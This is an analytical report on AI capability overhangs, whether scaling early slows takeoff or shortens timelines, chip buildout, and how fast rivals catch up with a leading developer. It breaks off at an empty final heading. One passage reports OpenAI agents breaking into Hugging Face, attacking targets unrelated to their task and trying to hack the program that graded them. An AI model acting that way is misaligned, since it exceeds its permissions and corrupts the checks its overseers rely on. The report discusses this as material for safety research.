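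He told Conjecture that its post needed to "get quantitative" to be useful. He estimated that the harm safety research does by speeding up AI is between 1% and 10% of the research's value, and after some corrections he put it nearer 1%. That estimate is a reason not to worry much about the side effects of safety work, but it has little bearing on a company that spends billions of dollars on a training run, where acceleration is the main effect.

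People still misread Christiano on this point three years later. In March 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew on these posts in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, and a commenter objected to how he described the argument. Ngo agreed that his wording might suggest Christiano favoured speeding up AI to prevent overhangs, and changed it to say that preventing them could largely offset the harm. The commenter objected to "offset" too, because a smaller overhang only makes the side effects less bad, and the work still needs some other benefit to be worth doing.

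Christiano and Conjecture mostly agreed about the policy. Christiano thought faster progress had gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and Conjecture would have dated the change to GPT-2.

Neither had much evidence about how much of the lost time is later regained. A researcher at AI Impacts joined the discussion and described preliminary, unpublished work on the history of AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If AI is similar, none of the lost time is regained, but the loss doesn't grow either. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right, which suggests that the data were weak evidence.

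### A plan that needs good behaviour later

Alexander tried to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, and came up with three arguments for burning time now:

- **The race.** A responsible developer with a two-year lead should keep it until dangerous AI is close, because a two-year slowdown then would be worth more than one now.
- **Compute.** If researchers find the best algorithms early, further progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they don't, an AI with an IQ of 200 might find the algorithms itself and quickly reach an IQ of 1,000.
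- **The fire alarm.** It would be better for AI to do something frightening five years before superintelligence than five months before, so that governments have time to respond.

The compute argument is about algorithmic overhang, not the spare chips Altman worried about, so it is a stronger case for early research than for large training runs.

Alexander doubted that the trade would work. OpenAI had thought it was building a lead, but Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI releasing its own. A lead of a few months is too short to allow a two-year slowdown. The plan also depends on companies that race today behaving responsibly when the stakes are highest. They would have to use their lead to make AI safer rather than to launch profitable products, and governments would have to respond sensibly to the first crisis.

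These doubts change Christiano's calculation. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone gets the half-year back and uses it well, time near the end has to be worth four times as much as time now, instead of twice as much, for the world to break even.

Conjecture also thought people were likely to misjudge the odds. Money, prestige and published papers all reward those who make AI more capable, so people will come up with clever arguments for doing so more quickly than arguments against. Any one group can also go ahead without the others' agreement. Conjecture therefore wanted the case for acceleration to be overwhelming before anyone acted on it. Shah replied that social pressure among alignment researchers ran against acceleration, and that hardly anyone had put effort into arguing for it. That may be a fair defence of Shah's colleagues, but it doesn't apply to a company that sells AI and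 argues that scaling is good for safety.

### Altman's chip plan

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this contradicted Altman's stated reason for hurrying, which was to avoid an overhang. Lovely argued that producing far more chips would add to the overhang, which would both shorten timelines and speed up takeoff. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full sum, but even 1% of it would have nearly doubled the previous year's global spending on chipmaking equipment.

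Others made the same charge, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that the move invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy" (quoted by a commenter under the forum version of Lovely's article). Daniel (2024) reports in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman publicly told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail. In that reply, he didn't explain what had happened to the worry about overhang.

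GPT-2 cost about $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million, according to the rough figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*. If costs keep rising this steeply, developers will soon reach the limits on chip production that the smoothing argument relies on. They therefore have a reason to raise those limits, as Altman was trying to do.

One defence came from readers who thought the number of chips mattered less than whether progress was continuous. Logan Zoellner argued that the danger is a sudden jump when AGI arrives, and that the first AGI will have fewer easy opportunities to seize power if people already use AI that is nearly as good to protect their money, defend their computers and do research. Zoellner extended this argument to technology in general, suggesting that a shortage of advanced chip factories was also a kind of overhang.

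Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AGI would arrive tomorrow, the fastest possible takeoff. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AI would afterwards develop just as quickly as it would have without the pause. So speeding *everything* up can't produce a slow takeoff. Anyone who wants one has to identify the bottleneck that holds back dangerous AI and speed up everything else. If that bottleneck is chips, as Altman apparently thought in 2023, making more of them is the one thing to avoid. Zoellner conceded that he might have got carried away with the idea of overhangs everywhere.

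Gerald Monroe, who works on AI chips, had a better version of the defence. He imagined a world that ignores AI for twenty years while chips improve. Computing would then be 256 times cheaper, and the $7 trillion worth of chips would cost $27 billion. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre instead, developers see what each addition does before they make the next one. Monroe admitted that Altman's plan would make takeoff faster, but he didn't think it would become too fast for people to react.

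Monroe also argued that chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI. Byrnes replied that factories make whatever sells best, and that a larger industry would make all kinds of chips cheaper.

Monroe's defence works only if chips already in use can't contribute to a sudden burst of progress. But their owners can reassign them, and a much better algorithm would make every installed chip more useful at once. Byrnes and Lovely assume that chips are the main bottleneck. If AGI instead depends on an idea nobody has had yet, more chips may not bring it much closer, though they would still speed up what happens after it arrives.

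Monroe also suggested building early because investors will pour trillions into chips anyway once AGI exists, so investing beforehand spreads out the increase. But this smoothing argument applies poorly to factories. Spare chips are dangerous because someone can use them quickly, whereas Monroe himself assumed that new factories would take about five years to start producing. Even a sudden rush of investment couldn't produce chips right away. That delay is one of the few reliable limits on a late burst, and building the factories in advance removes it.

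Lovely's charge therefore holds against the reason Altman gave in 2023. It doesn't refute his separate claim that people adapt better when they see AI improve gradually, or show that he was acting in bad faith. One reader of the forum version suggested that Altman might think faster AI is good for people alive today. That position would be consistent, but it would mean overhang was never his real reason to hurry.

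Altman didn't get $7 trillion for chips, but OpenAI is still buying them on a large scale. In 2025 UnHerd described a $1 trillion spending spree by OpenAI, including a $300 billion contract with the computing company Oracle and a deal for about $200 billion of chips from AMD. Lovely later put the year's deals at up to $1.5 trillion and thought the article had aged well.

### What the two sides agree on

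The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Shah wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody in the debate thought advancing AI capabilities was good in every respect, and he counted the loss of time for alignment research as a real drawback. Many people who want to slow AI down accept that overhangs can be harmful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, for example, lists them among the ways restraint could backfire. Even Alexander granted that researchers could probably do better work with more advanced models. The remaining disputes are mostly about how large these effects are and what other people will do.

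| Disputed question | Smoothing argument | Shortening argument |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the lost time comes back? | A substantial part, perhaps half | Unknown, and possibly none |
| How much more is late time worth? | Several times as much, because researchers can study dangerous AI directly | Somewhat more, but there is plenty to do now |
| What do new chips do? | Developers absorb them gradually | They add to what a late burst could use |
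| Will developers slow down near the end? | They can, if they have a lead or an agreement | Competition and profit will probably stop them |

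## How much later progress does early scaling use up, and is the trade worth it?

To accept the trade, someone has to believe that a late year is worth more than an early one. A short formula gives how much more, based on how much of the lost time is regained, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer scales faster and reaches today a level of capability that was otherwise due in *A* years. Transformative AI then also arrives sooner, but perhaps by less than *A* years. Let *f* be the fraction of the head start that survives until then, so that arrival moves forward by *fA* years. The world loses *A* years with weaker AI and gains (1 − *f*)*A* years between the new level and transformative AI. If a late year is worth *v* early years, the gain equals the loss when *v*(1 − *f*)*A* = *A*, which means that

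*v* = 1/(1 − *f*).

The size of the head start affects how much good or harm the trade does, but not whether the trade is worth making.

| *f* | Arrival moves forward, per year of head start | Late time gained | A late year must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 months | 9.6 months | 1.25 early years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 early years |
| 0.8 | 9.6 months | 2.4 months | 5 early years |

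The middle row is Christiano's half-year estimate. He also gave a larger example that implies the same fraction. He thought that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020, AI might have reached its early-2023 level in 2018. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years, because the step from GPT-3 to that level would have taken eight years instead of three. Both figures are Christiano's guesses, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the fraction.

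He guessed that later safety work would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the work done in 2023, which seems well above the threshold of two. But he thought the average gap was smaller, and he still judged that faster progress was probably harmful by then, especially if dangerous AI was very close.

The formula treats all late time alike, which may make the trade look better than it is. On Christiano's account, progress slows once AI companies have bought up the available chips and must wait for new factories. The regained months would then come soon after the burst of scaling, when models are only a little better than before. A developer that scaled up in 2023 may mostly have given the world more time with the models of 2024. In that case, *v* should be the value of those months, which could be well below the value of the last months before transformative AI.

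If *f* is 1, faster scaling early on adds no time to the late period, so no value of *v* makes the trade worthwhile. AI Impacts' rough data on past technologies pointed toward an *f* of 1. If *f* is above 1, faster scaling shortens both the early and late periods.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to slowing down. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* described a temporary slowdown after which progress partly catches up with its old trend. In that scenario, powerful AI arrives later, but "crunch time", the critical period just before it, is shorter.

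### What decides how much comes back

The value of *f* is 1 if AI's current capability alone determines the speed of progress, and 0 if progress depends entirely on things that happen at their own pace, such as chipmakers building factories and students finishing their training. Christiano's estimate lies in between.

An equation in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how a head start in algorithms can fade. They use a standard economic model of research:

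d*Q*/d*t* = *k* · *E*^λ · *Q*^(1 − β)

Here *Q* is the quality of AI algorithms and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly research speeds up with more compute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *k* is a constant. Each year, *Q*^β therefore grows by an amount proportional to *E*^λ, however good the algorithms already are, so an extra burst of experiments adds a fixed amount to a total that is growing ever faster.

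Suppose λ is 1 and experimental compute grows fivefold a year. A burst of research that puts researchers a month ahead today will put them only about six days ahead a year from now, because by then they will do five times as much research in a month. On this model, the further away transformative AI is, the less an early burst brings it forward.

Extra spending on training runs can also fade, but only under a certain condition. In *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) divides the growth of training compute into two phases. During the ramp-up, training runs grow because developers spend more each year and each dollar buys more compute. The ramp-up ends when the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to. After that, training runs grow almost entirely because hardware gets cheaper, with a small contribution from growth in the world economy.

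Gloor points out that the smoothing argument works only if transformative AI needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives during the ramp-up, scaling now mainly makes it come sooner. It hardly slows takeoff, because developers can still spend much more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until spending reaches a ceiling of 100 times today's level. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.4 a year to this growth, and higher spending contributes the rest. If the developer instead raises its spending tenfold at once, then continues at the usual growth rate until it reaches the same ceiling, it will be about 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5) ahead of its original schedule during the ramp-up.

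| Compute that transformative AI needs, relative to today | Arrival without the lead | Arrival with the lead | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.86 years | 1.43 years | 1 |
| 250 times | 3.43 years | 2.72 years | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times | 6.84 years | 6.84 years | 0 |

If transformative AI needs 100 times today's compute, early scaling keeps its whole lead. If it needs 1,000 times, both paths hit the spending ceiling years beforehand and have the same compute from then on. Transformative AI then arrives at the same time on both paths, but with early scaling, the climb from 100 to 1,000 times today's compute takes 5.4 years instead of 4. This is the best case for the smoothing argument. In practice, early scaling would probably still bring arrival forward a little, and it could bring it forward a lot if impressive early models persuaded investors to raise the ceiling.

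In this example *f* is close to one half only in a narrow band near the ceiling. But the expected value of *f* is also one half for someone who thinks transformative AI is equally likely to need 100 or 1,000 times today's compute. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the threshold lies well beyond the ceiling, a late year has to be worth 1/*p* early years for the trade to be worthwhile. If that chance is one in five, a late year has to be worth five early years.

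### Uncertainty about the threshold

Gloor thought that in 2023 nobody could justify enough confidence that transformative AI would arrive only after the ramp-up. People who favoured scaling could still argue that its benefits if transformative AI arrives after the ramp-up outweigh its harm if transformative AI arrives earlier. Gloor doubted this because slowing down too late could be irrecoverable, whereas slowing down too early might still be fine. If dangerous AI is more than a decade away, it matters less if some developers get around the restrictions, because they can't yet build anything that threatens humanity.

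The campaign group PauseAI reasons similarly in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, which cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people who face an uncertain deadline should act as if the shortest one were correct. Taken literally, this would mean abandoning every project that might not finish in time, including training new researchers. The advice is more useful as a warning against plans that work only if there is plenty of time. Gloor's asymmetry also has a weakness, because slowing down too early is harmless only if governments can still slow AI down later, when developers may have a large stock of unused compute.

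Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Limits on building data centres could end this ramp-up sooner. If transformative AI arrives before the ramp-up ends, most of a lead in spending would probably remain.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how much this slowdown would delay later milestones. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete. In their model, when compute growth slows, time horizon growth slows by the same proportion. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the past trend would suggest. The hardest milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress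 towards them happens after 2028. Extra spending today would also bring these milestones forward the least.

The researchers tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used the same methods with different amounts of compute. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results well, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers didn't consider the evidence decisive. A bigger problem is that their model leaves out AI speeding up AI research, which has already made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Progress in the later phase may therefore slow much less than they forecast.

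### Algorithms have no spending ceiling

The two-phase model is about compute, but developers are getting much of their recent progress from other sources. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier. He attributed a large share of recent gains to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report on the statement, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

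A limit on spending doesn't make a better algorithm any less useful. In the invented example, suppose the tenfold lead comes from a method that makes all compute ten times as effective, and that nobody else would have found it. AI reaches the 1,000-fold threshold four years sooner, and the climb from 100 to 1,000 takes 1.4 years instead of 4, so transformative AI comes earlier and more suddenly. If other researchers would have found the method within a year or two anyway, the lead disappears and the arrival date doesn't change. So the value of *f* for an algorithm depends mostly on how long the field would have gone without it.

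Spending can also help researchers find better algorithms. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a design called mixture of experts makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. A developer that scales early may therefore discover some methods early too. Other developers would presumably discover them on reaching the same scale, so this algorithmic lead should fade much as a lead in spending does.

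Recent estimates of the effect of delays suggest that *f* varies enormously with what a developer speeds up or slows down. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, called "very substantial" for so close a race. But Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) reports that when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, which is about 6% of the delay. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

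*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study a rule that would make developers wait 60 days before using a new AI model for AI research. In the model, the rule delays superintelligence by 126 days. The wait applies to every new AI model, so this doesn't mean that *f* is about two. But if speeding up works like slowing down in reverse, starting one pretraining run early may bring superintelligence forward very little, while using each new AI model for AI research sooner may bring it forward a lot.

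### More spending can make the final rush faster

Gloor's main concern is how soon AI reaches a dangerous level. How fast it improves after that is a separate question, and extra spending may speed it up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines the period after AI can automate more than about 90% of cognitive work. Its author had thought that investing early might make this takeoff more gradual, but then built a simple model in which it made the takeoff steeper.

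Capability in the model depends on three things:

- how much money developers spend on training
- how much compute each dollar buys
- how much capability they get from each unit of compute, which the author calls software efficiency

The model adds up the logarithms of the three factors. Each factor can improve by only a fixed amount, so each has a limited pool of unused progress. Takeoff begins when the total reaches a set level, equivalent to 10³⁶ operations of compute. Before takeoff, developers use up the same small percentage of what remains in each pool every year. Once takeoff begins, the basic rate is a hundred times higher, though practical delays, such as building a new supercomputer, slow the use of some pools.

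Because takeoff always begins at the same level of effective compute, a developer that spends more gets there with less efficient hardware or software. If extra money supplies one more factor of ten, hardware and software together have to supply one fewer, and the improvements not yet made are still available when takeoff begins. AI systems doing research can make the software improvements especially quickly. Early spending therefore uses up the spending overhang but leaves a larger algorithmic overhang.

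The author tested what would happen if developers used up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff. The peak speed of takeoff rose about 10%, from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The author then accounted for a bigger training computer being able to run more copies of the finished model. A hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies, which together do about three times as much research. With this effect included, the same increase in spending raised the peak speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year.

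The author warns that these speeds are much more illustrative than predictive. Some of the parameters are arbitrary, and the author set others so that takeoff would begin near 2040. In Davidson's 2023 model, raising investment had a similar effect, but the post borrows several assumptions from Davidson, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

The result also depends on where spending stands when takeoff begins. If developers would have reached the spending ceiling by then anyway, investing early doesn't change the peak speed, and it gives researchers longer to study capable models. More investment makes takeoff faster only if spending hasn't yet peaked. Gloor makes the same distinction, but the unfavorable case is worse here because the world both loses time and gets a faster takeoff.

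A commenter objected that the spending pool isn't fixed but doubles every couple of years as the world produces more AI chips, so developers who spend quickly give it less time to grow. The author offered to try to correct the model. The correction would strengthen the smoothing argument, though by less if the extra spending also leads chipmakers to build more factories.

Another doubtful assumption is that developers can raise spending three times as fast without speeding up their software research. Much of the money pays for experiments, which improve algorithms. If developers used up all three pools three times as fast, the model would reach takeoff in a third of the time with the same amounts left in each pool. The peak speed would then be the same, so faster progress would shorten timelines without making takeoff smoother or rougher.

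The author concluded that work on software efficiency might make takeoff safer, particularly if it let people get more out of a model by spending more to run it. For example, having ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029 could be safer than having 10,000 suddenly become available in 2030. Christiano made a similar argument for improving agents early. Both are better arguments for learning to use existing models well than for training larger ones.

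### What a late year is worth

The trade also depends on the value of *v*. Amodei's September 2026 essay gives perhaps the strongest recent argument that time has become more valuable. He thinks slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have done much with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and studying them to learn about the risks of powerful AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

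Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That summer, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Researchers can now investigate why AI does such things, whereas in 2023 they mostly had to imagine such behavior. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

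Christiano had anticipated this argument. In 2023 he thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind about that year's progress. He might decide that faster progress had been a net benefit, because really good safety work hadn't begun until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. Amodei was running one of the companies that a pause would have stopped, so he has some reason to remember 2023 as he does. But he now wants to slow down the same company, and the models of 2023 could in fact do far less.

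Still, a weak model can be worth studying. Gloor argued in May 2023 that GPT-3 had been unusually valuable because it helped show which approach might lead to transformative AI and allowed new kinds of safety experiments. One of these was debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. The next model would not necessarily add as much. Gloor also thought crunch time might already have arrived. Policymakers had started to listen after ChatGPT's release, and some researchers thought transformative AI might need only a few changes to GPT-4 and much more compute.

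The value of early research depends partly on whether its results still apply to later models. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge gained now reduces the danger from every stronger AI system that follows, unless that knowledge loses its value. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that very little research from 2023 would have carried over. Nobody has measured how much carries over or how much protection a month of safety research provides, although Amodei's claim about an extra year or two depends on the latter.

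Some preparation takes years however good the models are. Suppose it takes two years to train a group of researchers, two more for them to develop a reliable test for dangerous models, and two more for governments to make the test compulsory. Better AI might shorten some of these steps, but nobody can fit them all into the final year. For work like this, an early year is as useful as a late one, so only the total time available matters. Scaling reduces that total by *fA* years, so the trade isn't worth making unless *f* is zero. With Christiano's figure, a one-year head start takes six months away from a six-year programme.

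The formula also assumes that every late year is worth the same, which may be wrong if safety requires some minimum amount of time. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project doesn't believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The group thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and in July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported. Another six months may achieve little if the safety work takes ten years and the world has two, but could be extremely valuable if Amodei is right that it takes only a year or two more.

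Months late in AI development are also more dangerous than earlier ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of each step to a stronger model from the danger of each month with an existing model. A slower final stretch spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the total danger from those months. Researchers have to achieve enough in the extra time to make up for the added danger.

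In the paper's arithmetic, a 1% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 11% over a year. If the danger after that year would otherwise be 75%, the paper's figure for a full-speed takeoff, an extra year lowers the total risk as long as research during it brings the later danger below about 72%. That seems like a small reduction. But if the later danger is only 10%, the extra year raises the total risk even if research removes the later danger completely. So people who expect the final stretch to be very dangerous have the most to gain from making it longer.

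The value of late time relative to early time, *v*, also changes as transformative AI gets closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". If he is right, a year lost by scaling faster now is itself a late year, so *v* is close to one. The trade needs *v* to be above one if any of the head start survives. Christiano thought faster progress had become harmful on balance around GPT-3, when he would still have said that later time was worth much more. On Amodei's account, the case for slowing down arose several years after that, by late 2026.

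A supporter of scaling could reply that the final months will be far more valuable than these, because AI may do much of the safety research itself by then. Gloor was sceptical of this in 2023, expecting AI to speed up easily automated tasks long before it could solve the core of the alignment problem or help governments cooperate. Gloor also pointed out that nobody can make the most useful period last indefinitely. Algorithms keep improving even if governments limit compute perfectly, so anyone who wants more time near the end has to start slowing down before transformative AI is obviously one step away.

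## Does one leading developer change the pace of the whole field?

A leading developer's rivals watch it closely, but the estimates of *f* so far mostly treat it as if it scaled alone. A new model can show rivals that a method works, draw investors into the whole industry, reveal techniques, supply answers for rivals to train on, or scare them into hurrying. But the leader may change little if its rivals were about to do the same thing, or if it only buys chips they would have used.

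### What rivals learned from GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. By December DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, but didn't publish it for another year. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and released a model of about the same quality, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, examines why these models appeared when they did.

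For most imitators of GPT-3, the main obstacle was getting compute, followed by finding engineers who had trained large models before. Google and DeepMind had plenty of both. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that such a model would be very useful and would predictably improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities seems to have helped imitators more than donated computing time or free software did. Cottier estimates that a full list of training settings saves an imitator only about 8% of the compute. A developer can therefore speed up its rivals even if it keeps its methods secret, because they can see from an impressive result where to spend their money.

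Cottier guesses that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, others would have taken about six months to discover a model that good or the scaling laws behind it. The guess is rough, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. Six months is a large effect for one company, but it is much less than the 23 months that passed before Meta's replica appeared, so the time one imitator takes to catch up is a poor guide to how much the leader sped up the field.

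### ChatGPT and the money that followed

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't released it to the general public. Google announced a competitor to ChatGPT within three months. The pressure from ChatGPT seems to have changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

The effect on investment is harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI's growth, the largest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026, an increase of more than 50% a year. The table shows a different pattern for training compute. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for the newer models and about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. It counts GPT-4 as a pre-ChatGPT model because OpenAI had already trained it when ChatGPT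 came out.

| Period | Models compared | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | About 4.5-fold a year |
| After ChatGPT | GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 3.9-fold a year |
| After ChatGPT | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 1.6-fold a year |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but neither is a sign that the largest training runs grew faster after ChatGPT. Much of the new money must have gone to other things, such as experiments and running models for customers.

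ChatGPT may still have affected training. Each step up costs more than the last, so growth might have slowed sooner if ChatGPT hadn't impressed investors. But ChatGPT may not have caused the rise in spending. GPT-4 would have impressed the same investors four months later, and cloud companies also build data centres for customers who don't use AI. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT can't separate these explanations, because nobody can observe the same years without it.

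The supply of chips also limits what more spending can achieve. Epoch AI's researchers find that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. While chips are scarce, a leader that buys more leaves fewer for its rivals, and serving a popular model uses chips that could have helped train the next one.

Moving chips from rivals to the leader speeds up the leader's research less than proportionally. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling a developer's chips would make its research about 1.4 times as fast. A chip shortage therefore weakens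 the leader's effect on the field's pace, at least until chipmakers respond to the high demand by building more factories.

### How quickly rivals catch up

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic and Google had released reasoning models by the end of March.

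R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The research firm SemiAnalysis has compared older open-weight models with OpenAI's, and the lags have mostly shortened.

| Leader's model | Model that caught up | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Rethink Priorities |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Rethink Priorities |
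| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | SemiAnalysis |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 months | SemiAnalysis |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |

The sources define catching up differently, so their exact figures aren't comparable. More recent data suggest that the lag has stopped shrinking. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and have averaged four months behind since January 2026. They are further behind in some areas. In October 2026 they were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, roughly matching the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had found, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

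A short lag between a leading developer's release and a rival's could mean that the leader sped up the field or that it made little difference. DeepSeek may have built R1 quickly because OpenAI had shown that reasoning models work, or because it was already close to building one.

Even if OpenAI did bring reasoning models forward, the field as a whole would have gained less time than the models did. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Suppose that without OpenAI, reasoning models would have arrived six months later. The top score would have risen by 3 points in those six months instead of 7, and would have stayed 4 points lower from then on. At 14 points a year, that is a delay of about three and a half months. The delay might be shorter, since developers would presumably have worked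 harder on models that don't reason in the meantime.

### Training on the leader's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how its developer produced them. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The rival needs access to the original model, authorized or not, but doesn't need its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

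Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead "overnight" by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal.

The size of the Chinese lag is some evidence for this. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. If American developers did research 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese developer working alone would fall almost six months further behind each year. Over three years the gap would grow by about seventeen months, more than the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded. So some of the leaders' progress probably reaches their followers. But Parrack's ratio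 is a rough estimate for 2026, and American developers may have had a smaller advantage before AI did so much of the research. Published papers and experienced staff could also account for some of the transfer.

Following is cheaper than leading. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's for GPT-3, partly because Meta had better chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated eleven times as much training compute. Better chips can't explain that difference, because compute is measured in operations, not dollars. Moonshot must have benefited from better methods, distillation or both.

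Distillation creates a problem for the argument from surprise, because releasing a model warns the public but also lets rivals distil it. A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals nothing to distil, but it also gives the public no warning.

### What developers try to hide

Developers' secrecy suggests they think sharing information would speed up their rivals. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

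OpenAI's chief scientist described a similar drawback when the company published pretraining losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the data gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. The figures show how well OpenAI's models predict text without explaining how OpenAI made them. The example of GPT-3 suggests that such figures can still help a rival decide what to try next.

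Secrecy alone is weak evidence, because companies also want to protect their profits, and preventing a race sounds like a nobler motive. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI know better than outsiders what would help a competitor, and both treated evidence of progress as valuable.

OpenAI's disclosure also put pressure on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and other developers to publish their own figures. Anthropic's chief science officer did so twelve days after OpenAI's post, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic was "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026). This suggests that companies copy each other's safety practices as well as their models.

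### Amodei's bargain

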